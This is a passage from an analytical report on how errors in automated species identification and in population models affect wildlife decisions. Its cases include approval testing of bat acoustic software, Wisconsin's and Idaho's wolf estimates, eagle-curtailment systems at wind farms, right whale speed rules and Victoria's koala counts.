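Agreement between algorithms can also fail to catch errors. *Optimizing passive acoustic sampling of bats in forests* used software that classifies each bat call with three algorithms. When the software accepts only the calls on which all three agree, 95.7% of its labels are correct, but it rejects 23.6% of calls as too ambiguous. All three algorithms rely on the same 19,636 reference calls, so an error in that collection could cause all three to make the same mistake. The rejected calls probably come disproportionately from species that sound alike, which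 would make those species seem scarcer than they are.

Expert review cannot always provide the answer an agency needs. *Variation in regional and landscape effects on occupancy of temperate bats* reports that two programs often gave conflicting results, so researchers classified the next year's high-quality calls by hand. They still combined some species, partly because those species' calls were so similar. One group included the endangered northern long-eared bat, so its results cannot show where that species lives.

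### Tests on new sites and with other methods

A classifier can do well on a test by recognising the background instead of the animal. A camera may photograph the same tree for months. If developers randomly divide its pictures between training and testing, the test will include scenes from the training data. A better test uses pictures from sites and seasons that were left out of training entirely.

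Converse and colleagues report that models tend to perform poorly in a new habitat, with a different sensor or at a different time of day. Hockerts and colleagues cite a test in which a British mammal classifier was substantially less accurate than expected on another team's camera-trap images. They also trained their own models on images that volunteers had disagreed about, to try to make the models work better on new data. This improved accuracy on difficult images from the same project but did not help the models adapt to images from a different one.

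Even a test at new sites checks only the labels unless someone knows how many animals live there. In the snow leopard experiment, researchers could measure errors in the population estimate because they knew there were 16 animals. Converse and colleagues say that true counts are usually unavailable for aerial surveys, whether people or software do the counting. Some of the practitioners they consulted were unsure how to validate automated surveys.

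Where a species does not live, the correct count is zero, so recordings from those places can be used to test identification software. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Testing Procedures, Performance Criteria and Approval Process for Automated Acoustic Bat ID* (2019) describes such tests, such as checking whether software reports Indiana bats in recordings from Newfoundland, far outside their range. The agency gives these tests less weight because a bat may occasionally stray. They also reveal only false positives, since there are no Indiana bats for the software to miss.

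When nobody knows the true number of animals, an agency can run a second method alongside the first. *Multi-state occupancy models of foraging habitat use by the Hawaiian hoary bat* compared sound recorders with video cameras at 20 sites. The recorders detected bats at 13 sites and the cameras at all 20. The study's occupancy models estimated that bats used all 20 sites, which suggests that such models can make up for missed animals.

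The second method may also use the same data. *Estimating population density of insectivorous bats based on stationary acoustic detectors* applied two population models to the same type of recordings. The models' estimates were similar for two rarely recorded species, but for the very active common pipistrelle, one estimate was about ten times the other. The lower estimate came from a model that uses only whether a species was recorded in each session, so it treats one call and a hundred calls alike. The researchers favoured the higher estimate, partly because it was comparable to published figures from elsewhere. Without those figures, the comparison would have shown only that at least one model was wrong.

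### How the US checks bat software

Bat surveys show how an agency can turn these ideas into rules. Developers in the United States may survey a site for bats before clearing trees or altering other habitat. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Range-wide Indiana Bat and Northern Long-Eared Bat Survey Guidelines* (2026) cover those two endangered species and the tricolored bat, which the agency has proposed to list as endangered. The guidelines are voluntary, but a survey that follows them and finds none of these bats normally counts as evidence of probable absence for at least five years. The surveys do not estimate population size.

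Surveyors leave out recorders for several nights and run the recordings through software the agency has approved. They must name the program in advance and cannot switch later, which prevents them from trying several and keeping the result they like best. This would otherwise be easy because the programs often disagree. Solick, Hopp and colleagues (2024), in *Automated echolocation classifiers vary in accuracy for northeastern U.S. bat species*, cite earlier studies in which programs agreed on only about 35–40% of recordings.

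The agency's 2019 procedure for approving programs uses a library of more than 2,500 sound files, including calls from bats of known species and noises such as insects and rain. Testers draw ten random sets of files and run each set through the program three times: once complete, once without the Indiana bat calls and once without the northern long-eared bat calls. To pass for a species, a program must detect it in all 20 runs that include its calls and wrongly report it in no more than two of the ten runs that don't. The agency asks people not to contribute files that developers have used for training, and drawing the sets at random makes it harder to design a program around the test.

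The test has a strict standard for missed bats but uses only 20 runs. Even if the runs were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%. The runs reuse the same ten sets, so they provide less evidence than independent runs would. A program that wrongly reported a species 30% of the time would still have about a 38% chance of passing the false-positive test.

Solick and colleagues tested three programs independently on 1,500 recordings, including 1,120 of bats that people had identified in the hand or, for visually distinctive species, in flight. Two of the programs, BCID and Kaleidoscope Pro, already had approval for the two endangered species. Recall varied widely:

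| Program | Northern long-eared bat | Indiana bat | Tricolored bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCID | 1% | 9% | 68% |
| Kaleidoscope Pro | 52% | 19% | 91% |
| SonoBat | 38% | 41% | 97% |

Most of the recordings were clear and contained a single bat, so Solick and colleagues expect worse results in ordinary surveys. The comparison may be unfair to BCID, which works on a simplified format and had to use converted recordings. The researchers asked the agency to reconsider its approval of BCID, especially for converted files. BCID remained on the approved list in March 2026, and the guidelines still mention converting files for use with it.

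A program can miss many recordings of a rare bat and still pass the approval test, because the test uses the program's result for a whole night. The program compares the number of files it has labelled as a species with the number that would be expected from misidentifying other bats. If the first number is sufficiently larger, the program reports that the species is likely to be present.

This method can miss a rare bat because the bat may not be recorded often enough. Hopp, Solick and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimators are ineffective for acoustic detection of rare bat species*, simulated 5,625 nights for each of two programs, using only recordings that the program had already identified correctly. Both programs needed about 8 to 10 files of a northern long-eared or Indiana bat before they reliably reported it. With only one file, they failed for every species.

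Few real nights would produce that many recordings. At Fort Drum, a military base in New York, northern long-eared bats accounted for about 0.3% of bat recordings after a fungal disease had reduced their numbers. Even a night with 475 bat recordings would include only one or two of this species.

Other studies found the same problem. *Second guessing the maximum likelihood estimator values for bat surveys* (Ford, De La Cruz and Thorne, 2024) examined 4,873 nights of recordings from individual sites. When the software labelled at least one file as an endangered bat but did not report the species as likely to be present, it had usually given only a few files that label. Ford (2025) found that tricolored bats can be "swamped" in this way by the calls of more common eastern red bats.

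Under the rules that Solick and colleagues described in 2024, a night needed no further checking for a species if the software did not report it as likely to be present. Hopp and colleagues recommended that experts review every file labelled as one of the three species, whatever the nightly result. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Automated Acoustic Bat ID Software Programs* (2026) reports that the nightly result was also unreliable in the agency's own tests for rare species with fewer than 15 files. Even one labelled file now requires the developer to either assume the species is present or have an expert review the recordings.

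The expert first checks the labelled files. For BCID and Kaleidoscope Pro, if the expert confirms none of these files, they also check the other high-pitched recordings, including those the software could not identify. This can find false negatives, which a review of the labelled files alone would miss.

However, the wider search happens only if the software has labelled at least one file as a protected bat; otherwise the analysis ends. Suppose a survey makes four recordings of northern long-eared bats and the programs have the recall that Solick and colleagues measured. Kaleidoscope Pro would miss all four about 5% of the time and SonoBat about 15%. With only two recordings, the figures would be 23% and 38%. In those cases, no expert would look at the recordings unless the software also mistook another bat for this species. Surveyors must keep the original files for five years, so the agency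 could estimate how often this happens by having experts check a random sample of surveys in which the software labelled no protected bats.

The stricter rule also sends more false positives to reviewers. Roby and Jordan (2024) set up nets and sound recorders together in eastern North Carolina, in an area with no capture records of northern long-eared bats. The software classified the species as probably present, but at six of the 12 sites the nets caught southeastern myotis, a common relative. The software most likely misidentified the calls, though northern long-eared bats may have been present and avoided the nets.

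Such a mistake can have serious consequences for the developer because further surveys under the guidelines cannot overturn a finding that a species is present. The developer's main chance to correct it is to have an expert review the recordings first. But according to the guidelines, the agency prefers reviewers to accept the software's label for a protected species unless they can clearly explain why the recording could not be of that species.

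This is a reasonable precaution when missing an endangered bat could lead to the loss of its habitat. It also makes a reviewer's agreement weaker evidence that the software was right, because the reviewer has seen its answer and has a reason to accept it. Solick and colleagues and Hopp and colleagues tested the programs but not the reviewers. An agency could measure how much reviewers defer to the software by giving them recordings of known bats, some with wrong software labels. It would hide the labels from half of the reviewers and compare how many mistakes each group makes.

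The agency retests Kaleidoscope Pro and SonoBat only when their developers change the classifier. It automatically approves updates that affect only other features, such as the user interface. This avoids needless testing but depends on knowing that an update leaves the identifications unchanged. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings would be an easy way to check.

Independent tests also go out of date. SonoBat's classifier for the northeastern states changed after the study by Solick and colleagues, so Hopp and colleagues had to measure its accuracy again. By March 2026 the agency had approved an even newer version and a newer classifier for Kaleidoscope Pro. The recall figures in the table therefore show how badly approved software can perform on difficult species, but they don't measure the current versions.

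### The dispute over Wisconsin's wolf model

The dispute over Wisconsin's wolf estimate is mainly about the population model. People record wolf tracks in the snow, and the state's "scaled occupancy model" uses these records to estimate how much land wolf packs occupy. It divides that area by the average territory size to get the number of packs, then multiplies by the average pack size to get the number of wolves. If real territories are 10% larger than the state assumes, the estimate will be 10% too high even if every track was identified correctly.

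Treves and Santiago-Ávila call their four tests accuracy, precision, sensitivity and reproducibility. They use "precision" to mean a narrow margin of error, not the share of a classifier's labels that are correct.

Treves and Santiago-Ávila cite simulations by the model's own developers, in which the method estimated 1.38 to 1.9 times the true number of territories when wolf territories filled the available land. They found no sign that the state had corrected for this. If the smaller error applied in full to the state's 2022 estimate of 972 wolves, the real number would be about 700. They also say that the state counts some areas as occupied from single tracks, which may come from lone wolves passing through.

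Their comparison with the state's older method is less convincing. In 2020 the older count fell below the new model's uncertainty interval. The older method tried to count every pack and could have missed some, so the difference does not show which figure was wrong. Both methods also used the same snow-tracking data, so comparing them could not reveal misidentified tracks.

Treves and Santiago-Ávila object that the state emphasized a single most likely number. Land area, territory size and pack size are all uncertain, and multiplying them produces a wide range of plausible totals. They want the state to publish the full distribution and give the population as a range.

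Treves and Santiago-Ávila base their objection about the model's sensitivity on the February 2021 hunt, in which hunters legally killed 218 wolves. The developers had tested the model only on winters when the law protected wolves. After the hunt, the state's estimate of occupied land rose slightly, and its pack count fell only from 292 to 288. Treves and Santiago-Ávila argue that the model included packs that no longer existed, partly because it used data from earlier years.

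The stable number of packs does not prove this. Hunters killed fewer than one wolf per pack on average, so many packs could have survived with fewer members, although killing a few wolves can break up a pack. The state's population estimate fell from 1,195 before the hunt to 972 in spring 2022, which suggests that most of the estimated decline came from smaller packs. But this does not show that the estimated decline was as large as the real one.

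The strongest criticisms are about reproducibility. The state's documents give two different definitions of core wolf range. One covers areas with confirmed pack activity in at least one of the previous four years, while the other can be read as covering only areas with activity throughout those years. The 2022 estimate also included survey block 167, which nobody had surveyed that winter. The winter before, 40% of blocks had fewer than three surveys, which Treves and Santiago-Ávila say broke the state's own quality rules. Estimates of territory size came from fewer than two dozen GPS-collared wolves and relied on an analyst's judgement.

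Releasing the data and code would let outsiders see how much each of these choices changed the result. They could remove block 167, try both definitions of core range and have a second analyst redraw the territories. But they could not tell whether a track in the snow had come from a wolf.

In 2024, state-funded scientists, including some of the model's developers, defended the state's figures and criticised a related forecast by Treves and a colleague. They found an error in the forecast's code and disputed its assumptions about births and deaths. They also compared the forecast with the state's spring 2022 estimate of 972 wolves (95% interval 812 to 1,193), which they called the "actual estimated" population.

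Treves (2025) replied in *Uncertainty and precaution in hunting wolves twice in a year* that correcting the error had not changed the forecast's conclusions. Treves mainly objected to treating the state's estimate as the actual population. The estimate had not been peer-reviewed, and the state had not published the underlying tracking data. Nobody had validated wolf track identification since 2000, when a state test suggested substantial differences between agency staff and volunteers. Radio tracking from aircraft verified the size of fewer than 13% of packs.

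Treves is right that the state's estimate could not settle the argument, because it came from the model in dispute. The forecast could not settle it either, because it depended on uncertain assumptions about how many wolves had been born and died. The two disagreed, but neither was an independent test of the other.

Treves suggests that independent scientists test the state's 2025 estimate, perhaps with genetic methods. DNA from droppings can identify individual wolves, so researchers could estimate the population by capture-recapture without assuming a territory size or relying on tracks. Idaho has compared its camera-based estimates with genetic ones. In Wisconsin, researchers would need to repeat the test after a hunt to find out whether the model detects the decline.

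## What overcounts and undercounts do to decisions

An error in a population estimate changes a decision only if the correct figure would have led to a different one. For example, a plan might allow a wolf hunt when there are at least 500 wolves. If the real number is 900 and the estimate is 1,100, the agency is wrong by 22%, but the hunt would have gone ahead with the correct figure too. If the real number is 480 and the estimate is 520, an error of 8% opens a hunt that the plan forbids. An agency therefore needs the most accuracy when a population is close to the threshold.

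A quota set as a percentage of the estimate has no such buffer, because any error in the estimate changes the number of animals that hunters may kill. Officials can still choose a different number, as Montana's commission did when it set a higher wolf quota than its agency had recommended.

### How a wrong estimate changes a quota

Suppose a population of 400 animals grows by 25% a year before hunting, and an agency lets hunters kill 20% of the number it estimates. If the estimate is correct, hunters kill 80 animals and 420 remain at the end of the year, a 5% increase. If the estimate is 600, they kill 120 and 380 remain, a 5% decrease. The population shrinks whenever the estimate is above 500, because hunters then kill more than the 100 animals added that year.

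What happens next depends on whether the estimate falls as the population does:

| Estimate used each year | Animals after 1 year | After 5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 420 | 511 | 591 |
| 50% too high | 380 | 310 | 265 |
| Always 600 | 380 | 236 | 3 |
| 25% too low | 440 | 644 | 857 |

An estimate that is always 50% too high does a lot of damage, but it also falls by 5% a year, so the agency can see the decline in its figures and cut the quota. An estimate stuck at 600 gives no warning, so hunters keep killing 120 animals a year from a shrinking population, and after eight years almost none are left. Treves and Santiago-Ávila fear a less extreme version of this in Wisconsin. They argue that the model used there kept counting wolf packs that hunters had destroyed.

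The undercount lowers the number of animals hunters may kill in the first season from 80 to 60. They make up some of that loss later because the animals they spare breed. By the eighth season, hunters would be killing about 117 animals a year, compared with 113 under the correct estimate. This assumes that the habitat can feed the larger population, which it often can't.

### Why the two errors differ in cost

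An overcount can lead an agency to allow irreversible losses, whereas the agency can lift needless restrictions caused by an undercount once it has better figures. This is the main argument for preferring estimates that err on the low side.

The argument has exceptions. A family that goes without a winter's food, or a developer who abandons a project, may never recover the loss. Undercounts can also harm wildlife where animals are too numerous. Koalas at very high densities strip the trees they feed on and then starve, so an agency that underestimates them may act too late.

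Suppose a port can slow its ships whenever a whale might be nearby. If *p* is the chance that a whale is there, *L* is the expected harm from not slowing when it is, and *C* is the cost of slowing, the port should slow its ships when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 200 times *C*, slowing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a whale is above 0.5%. Most of the slowdowns would then be unnecessary, but the policy would still be right because failing to slow for a whale does so much more harm than slowing when none is there.

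Shipping companies and conservationists may accept the same detection data and the same estimate of *p* but still choose different thresholds, because statistics can't settle how many ship delays are justified to protect one whale. If false alarms lead captains to start ignoring warnings, the real warnings also become less effective.

### A rule that accounts for uncertainty

US law on marine mammals builds caution into the limit itself. For each population, the government calculates a "potential biological removal" level, the number of animals that human activity can kill each year while still letting the population recover or stay healthy. NOAA Fisheries' *Potential Biological Removal Levels* gives the formula:

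allowed deaths = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

The standard minimum estimate is the number that the true population has an 80% chance of exceeding, if the model is right. The maximum growth rate is how fast the population would grow if it were small. The recovery factor is between 0.1 and 1, and Taylor, Scott and colleagues give 0.1 as the default for endangered species.

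The table shows the effect for three surveys, each with a best estimate of 10,000 whales. It uses a maximum growth rate of 4% and a recovery factor of 0.5.

| 95% interval | Minimum estimate | Allowed deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200–12,200 | 9,190 | 92 |
| 6,800–14,700 | 8,460 | 85 |
| 3,400–29,600 | 6,270 | 63 |

For the same best estimate, the widest interval gives a limit almost a third lower than the narrowest does. Fishing companies that want a higher limit therefore have a reason to support better surveys. Under a rule that used only the best estimate, they would gain nothing from reducing the uncertainty.

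Exceeding the limit does not automatically stop the activity. If commercial fishing pushes deaths above it, the agency must convene a team to draw up a plan for bringing them back below the limit within six months, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions*. *Application of potential biological removal methods to seabird populations* states that if deaths stay below the limit, a depleted population should, given enough time, have a 95% chance of exceeding half the number its habitat can support. It adds that the rule is hard to apply to seabirds because researchers can't directly measure their total numbers or maximum growth rate.

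The rule responds only to the uncertainty that the interval includes. If software overcounted the 10,000 whales by 50% and the model did not include the error, the agency might report 15,000 with a narrow interval and allow 138 deaths instead of 92. A recovery factor below 1 leaves some margin for such errors. With a factor of 0.5, an estimate twice the true number produces the same limit as a correct estimate with a factor of 1. But that margin also has to cover errors in the growth rate and in the number of recorded deaths.

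### Bowhead whales and the 1977 ban

To prove that a wrong estimate did harm, one must show that a correct estimate would have led to a different decision and that the actual decision caused a loss. The best-documented case is an undercount that harmed hunters, and it happened before agencies used automated estimation software.

Inupiat communities in northern Alaska hunt bowhead whales for food, and the hunt is central to their culture. In 1977 the International Whaling Commission, which sets limits on whaling, withdrew the exemption that had allowed the hunt. Scientists believed that at most about 2,000 bowheads remained in the region. Hunters struck more than 100 that year, many of which sank or escaped wounded. The whalers replied that there were far more bowheads, and that observers missed many that travelled under the ice or too far offshore to see.

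Before the next spring's hunt, the commission replaced the ban with a quota of 12 whales landed or 18 struck. Researchers later put underwater microphones near the ice edge and heard whales passing out of sight of the people counting them. Analyses that allowed for these whales put the 1978 population at roughly 4,800, and by 2011 the estimated population had reached about 17,000.

A hundred strikes would be 5% of 2,000 whales but about 2% of 4,800. Over the next three decades the population grew by more than 3% a year while a limited hunt continued. The first restrictions were therefore probably much tighter than the whales needed, and communities lost food and part of a tradition as a result. The number of wounded whales that hunters lost was still a reason for some limit.

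A cautious formula would not have prevented this harm. The marine mammal rule lowers the limit when a count is uncertain, so it would have made a quota based on the early figures even smaller. Evidence about the whales that observers could not see corrected the mistake, and the hunters had offered some of that evidence from the start.

### Stopping wind turbines for eagles

Some wind farms use cameras and software to stop turbines when an eagle approaches. An operator needs to know both whether the software recognises eagles and how many deaths the shutdowns prevent. The dispute over IdentiFlight, a system at the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, is about how many deaths it prevents.

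*Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022) describes when the system stops a turbine. The system surrounds each turbine with two imaginary cylinders, which had radii of 150 and 350 metres for most of the study. If the software classifies an object as an eagle with at least 90% confidence and the object enters the inner cylinder, the turbine always stops. If the bird is between the two cylinders, the turbine stops only if the bird's speed and direction suggest a collision within a set time, which was 10 seconds at first and later 15. The turbine never stops for a bird outside the outer cylinder.

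A missed eagle may die, while a false alarm costs electricity. McClure (2021) reports that the system markedly increased the number of shutdowns.

The first evaluation, McClure, Rolek and colleagues' *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (2021), compared eagle deaths before and after installation with those at a nearby wind farm without the system. It found 82% fewer deaths than expected, with an interval of 75% to 89%, which is narrow for something as rare and variable as eagle deaths.

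Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, argued that the study's result came from four errors. The study compared a four-year average with a single later year, without accounting for how much deaths vary from year to year. It drew a conclusion about cause from one site. It assumed that any change at the comparison site would have happened at the treated site too. It left out seven of the 42 reported deaths without a clear reason. Huso and Dalthorp's corrected estimate was a 50% reduction, but the interval ran from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

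McClure's team had already published its 2022 analysis, which used more data and addressed several similar criticisms. It left out the year when workers were installing the system and compared 66 identical turbines at each site. Searchers had found 18 eagle carcasses at the treated site in the four years before installation and two in the 16 months after. At the comparison site they found seven and then four. After correcting for carcasses that searchers had missed, the team estimated these death rates:

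| | Eagle deaths a year before | Eagle deaths a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Site with IdentiFlight | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Comparison site | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Deaths at the comparison site roughly doubled. A similar rise at the treated site would have meant about 9.5 deaths a year without the system, and the 1.5 a year with it is about 84% fewer. The team's figure, from the full range of plausible rates, was 85%. If deaths at the treated site would instead have stayed at 4.5 a year, the reduction was only about 66%. A large part of the apparent benefit therefore depends on a few carcasses at the comparison wind farm.

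The new interval, 12% to 100%, was far wider than the original. McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2023) argued in a formal reply, *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations*, that Huso and Dalthorp's approach supports the system once it includes the comparison site and the dates the team had chosen in advance.

The 2022 results make it likely that the system reduced deaths at this wind farm, but they don't show by how much. The evidence still comes from one treated site, and both teams want studies at others. The size of the reduction matters to a regulator considering a wind farm that would otherwise kill ten eagles a year. An 82% reduction would leave about two deaths, a 50% reduction five, and a 12% reduction almost nine. If the regulator approved more turbines because it assumed an 82% reduction, the turbines could kill many more eagles than it expected. The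 dispute shows that this risk exists, but not that any regulator has made this mistake.

### Slowing ships for right whales

The dispute over right whales is about failing to notice an animal in time. About 384 North Atlantic right whales remain. Since 2008 the US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) has required most vessels of 65 feet or more to travel at 10 knots or less in certain areas off the east coast during the seasons when whales are usually there.

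Outside those areas and seasons, NMFS asks ships to slow down voluntarily after three or more right whales are detected. Since 2020, a single whale call picked up by an underwater recorder has also been enough to trigger a request. Typically, software flags likely calls and an analyst checks them.

In March 2026, NMFS announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it was considering replacing the fixed seasonal limits with zones based on detections and other technology for avoiding whales. It said the new measures should protect whales at least as well while reducing the burden on businesses. The notice was a request for information and did not change the rule. It received 135,329 comments.

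The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that speaks for small businesses, supported the plan in *Advocacy Supports NMFS Effort to Modernize Vessel Speed Rule* (2026). Conservationists told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in *Critically endangered right whale faces protections rollback* (2026) that nobody had fully developed the technology or proved that it works. "Detection is a diagnosis, not a treatment," Regina Asmutis-Silvia of the charity Whale and Dolphin Conservation said in the Endangered Species Coalition's *NOAA Risks Extinction of Endangered Whales by Weakening Vessel Speed Rule*.

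There is a reasonable case for using detections. A seasonal speed limit slows large ships every day, even when no whale is near, which has the same effect as many false positives. It can also miss whales, because NMFS drew the areas from observations made before 2008 and the whales' distribution has since changed.

A system based on detections would slow fewer ships unnecessarily, but it could leave undetected whales unprotected. The Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a federal body that advises on marine mammals, points out that recorders can't detect a whale that isn't calling. Preliminary data also suggest that recorders work less well in the mid-Atlantic and the Southeast than farther north. Right whales give birth in the Southeast, and mothers with calves are especially vulnerable to ships, so the missed whales may include those whose deaths would most harm the population.

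Neither the NMFS notice nor the commission's letter gives rates of missed or false detections, which anyone comparing the two systems would need. An example shows why. NMFS found that 81% of vessels obeyed the seasonal limits in 2018–19. Suppose recorders detect whales on 70% of the days when whales are present:

| System | Share of ships that slow when whales are present |
|---|---|
| Seasonal limit, 81% of ships obey | 81% |
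| Mandatory limit after a detection, 81% obey | 57% |
| Voluntary request after a detection, 20% comply | 14% |

The 70% and 20% are invented, but NMFS did find that only a small portion of ships slowed for voluntary requests. Automatic messages to ships could help. In a pilot project that began in Massachusetts, 63% of vessels breaking the seasonal limit slowed after receiving one. If that happened everywhere, compliance would rise from 81% to about 93%, and a mandatory system would need to detect whales on 87% of the days they were present to match today's protection. However, NMFS can send the same messages under the seasonal limits, so they are a poor argument for abolishing those limits.

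Even a correct detection helps only if it reaches the ship in time. Some survey teams report sightings within two hours, while others wait until the end of the day. The commission cites a study which found that a large cruise ship at normal speed could not take effective action to avoid whales first detected less than 1,000 metres ahead.

Under the marine mammal rule, the limit for right whales is 0.7 deaths a year. A minimum estimate of about 370 whales, a maximum growth rate of 4% and a recovery factor of 0.1 would produce that figure. Ships probably killed ten right whales in US waters between 2017 and May 2026, or about one a year, and fishing gear killed others. With fewer than 70 breeding females left, one missed detection could have lasting consequences for the population.

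The evidence for the current rule is not perfect either. Recorded deaths from ship strikes fell from ten in the decade before the rule to four in the decade after, but recorded injuries rose, possibly because people were looking harder. As with the eagles, the numbers are small and come from a comparison over time, this time without a comparison site. Separate research also supports slow speeds, showing that they make collisions less likely to kill.

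The commission wants NMFS to measure how much the current rule reduces the risk before replacing it, and to add detection technology to the seasonal limits in the meantime. For any system that relies more on detections, it also suggests a safeguard in which a speed limit could take effect automatically if monitoring in an area falls below a set level. A broken recorder would then slow ships down instead of making the area appear free of whales. The 2026 plan's danger to whales is still potential, since it depends on what NMFS adopts.

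### Koala estimates in Victoria

In 2026, the Australian state of Victoria cut its koala estimate by about half, although the population apparently hadn't fallen by that much. The two estimates were produced in very different ways.

Heard and Ramsey (2020) produced the earlier estimate in *Modelling Koala abundance across Victoria*. They collected about 2,000 counts that people had made over 15 years, mostly for other purposes, and modelled how koala density varied with climate, landscape and food trees. The model predicted 412,948 koalas in the state's native forest and woodland and 46,917 in its eucalypt plantations, about 460,000 in all.

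Heard and Ramsey acknowledged that their most reliable counts came disproportionately from southern areas with many koalas, and that large parts of the state had few counts or none. The model explained 97% of the variation in the counts used to build it, but only 47% when it used environmental data alone, as it had to in places without counts. They recommended standardised surveys to improve the estimate.

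The state carried out such a survey in 2023 and 2024. Teams visited 182 sites, walked set routes to count koalas and used sound recorders to find them where they were scarce, according to the Arthur Rylah Institute's *The Great Victorian Koala Survey*. A new model then estimated the 2024 population at 225,000, with a 90% interval of 181,300 to 276,600. That range is entirely below the earlier model's 95% interval for native forest and woodland alone, which began at 324,772.

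The totals also cover different land. The new one includes only public land and plantations, while the earlier one included native forest and woodland on both public and private land, so some of the missing koalas may live on private land. The plantation figures are similar, at 46,917 and 51,700, so the drop comes entirely from the rest of the state. Focusing on Wildlife's *Victoria’s koalas in chronically poor health* (2026) says the survey report attributed the drop to different methods, not to a real decline. The earlier figure was probably too high, but comparing the two totals does not show by how much.

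The Koala Clancy Foundation, a campaign group, had already pointed out in 2024 that a national monitoring programme estimated 129,000 to 286,000 koalas for Victoria and South Australia combined. The Victorian government was then claiming far more for Victoria alone.

It is harder to show that the high figure changed a decision. The Victorian Government's *Koalas in Victoria* said that the 2020 estimates would inform its koala strategy and described the population as "close to half a million". The Victorian Government (2023) strategy said that koalas in Victoria and South Australia were not federally listed as threatened because their populations there were large. But 225,000 is also a large population, so the same reasoning could still apply after the correction. When the state published the new estimate, the Premier of Victoria's *$2.6 Million Boost For Victoria's Koalas* (2026) announced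 money for habitat, research and koala management.

As with India's tigers, the more serious risk is that a large total hides local losses. According to Focusing on Wildlife, Desley Whisson of Deakin University, a co-author of the survey report, said most of the koalas live in high-density areas and warned that koalas elsewhere could be disappearing unnoticed. The survey also found 29 of 68 captured koalas in such poor health that vets put them down, but there is no evidence that the earlier overcount caused their suffering.

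Estimates can also rise sharply when methods change. New South Wales raised its koala estimate to 274,000 in 2026 after surveying more than 1,000 places, partly with heat-detecting drones and sound recorders. News Of The Area's *NSW Government completes first statewide koala survey* (2026) reports that the state attributed the new figure to better technology and more extensive surveys. A campaigner's critique, *Problems With the Koala Baseline Model*, argues that the state's model overestimates koala numbers because it places many koalas on cleared land and relies mainly on male calls.

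The national koala estimate more than doubled in a year, but the monitoring programme warned that this did not necessarily mean there were more koalas. The politician Michael Kemp nevertheless used the increase to question whether koalas were in danger, asking, "How is that considered extinction?" (News Of The Area, 2026). If a government weakened protection for that reason, it would be responding to a change in method rather than to growth in the koala population.

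## The wolf estimates of Idaho and Montana

Idaho and Montana have the largest wolf populations in the western United States, and critics say both states overestimate their numbers. Congress ended federal protection for wolves there in 2011, and state commissions have set the hunting rules since. Both states want fewer wolves, but the federal government could restore protection if numbers fell too far. The population estimates therefore help determine how much hunting looks safe.

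The software Idaho used to sort its photographs worked well. The dispute is about how the state estimated its wolf population from them. Montana's model doesn't use image recognition, yet a revision in 2026 lowered the state's estimate by a third.

### Sorting ten million photographs

Idaho used to put radio collars on wolves in almost every pack and count the packs from the air. This became impractical as wolves spread, partly because hunters and trappers kept killing the collared animals. In 2019 the state switched to cameras. *Camera-Based Estimation of Statewide Wolf Abundance in Idaho* (Thompson, Hurley and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and its first three years of results.

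Staff put out an average of 555 cameras each summer, which took about 10 million pictures a year. MegaDetector scored each possible animal, person or vehicle in the pictures from 0 to 1. Staff looked only at pictures with a score of at least 0.8 and recorded the species themselves, so the software never had to tell a wolf from a coyote. Experts then checked every picture staff had labelled as either animal. The software flagged about 15% of the pictures as likely to contain something, which saved people from looking at more than 8 million a year.

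To find out what the filter missed, the state compared reviewers who used it with reviewers who looked at everything. Those using the filter found more than 99% of the wolves, elk, deer, bears and moose that the others found. If a 1% loss reduced the population estimate in proportion, it would lower an estimate of 1,500 wolves by about 15.

### From photographs to 1,500 wolves

The state then used a space-to-event model, which estimates the average area one would have to search at a single moment before finding a wolf. If there is one wolf for every 20 square kilometres, that area is 20 square kilometres, and with twice as many wolves it is 10.

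The model takes all the cameras at one moment, puts them in random order and adds up the ground that each can see until one of them shows a wolf. The density is then:

wolves per square kilometre = 1 ÷ average area searched before the first wolf

At most moments, none of the cameras shows a wolf. For example, 500 cameras that each see 40 square metres cover only 0.02 square kilometres in total. When none of them shows a wolf, the model records only that finding one would have required searching a larger area, and it combines this with the results from other moments. Suppose 100,000 moments add up to 2,000 square kilometres of searched ground, and 100 of those moments show a wolf. The density is 100 ÷ 2,000 wolves per square kilometre, or one wolf for every 20 square kilometres. In 30,000 square kilometres of habitat, that makes 1,500 wolves.

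This approach has advantages for estimating wolf numbers. Nobody has to recognise individual wolves or count the animals in each picture, and the estimate does not depend on how far wolves travel in a day.

Idaho's actual numbers were similar to those in the example. On average, 528 cameras were working, each with a view of about 39 square metres. The state analysed one moment every half-minute through July and August, or nearly 180,000 moments each summer. At the densities it estimated, a wolf would have been in view at only about 150 of them. The cameras took between 2,933 and 6,168 wolf pictures each summer, but most were taken between the moments that the model used.

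The state estimated density separately for areas where wolves were more and less likely to live. It multiplied each density by the area of good habitat for rendezvous sites, the places where packs keep their pups in summer. The totals hardly changed from year to year:

| Summer | Published estimate (95% interval) | Estimate with every camera included |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,545 (1,175–2,040) | 3,926 (3,368–4,609) |
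| 2020 | 1,556 (1,193–2,031) | No cameras left out |
| 2021 | 1,543 (1,177–2,024) | 2,595 (2,117–3,187) |

The last column shows how much the estimates depended on a few cameras. In 2019, wolves spent long periods in front of two cameras, which together took 3,143 wolf pictures. Thompson and colleagues left both out because the model assumes that sightings are independent, and a resting wolf is photographed repeatedly. Including them would have made the estimate two and a half times as high. The labels on those pictures were presumably correct, so better image recognition would not have helped.

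Leaving the cameras out was reasonable, and it produced the lower figure, which an agency trying to inflate its count would be unlikely to choose. But it relied on judgement, as in 2021, when the state removed a camera with 245 wolf pictures because wolves had been resting in front of it, and kept two cameras with more pictures. A random sample of places should include some resting spots, so removing every camera at one could make the estimate too low. Thompson and colleagues also tried averaging the results from many random selections of cameras, but for 2019 this still gave a much higher figure than removing that year's two cameras by hand.

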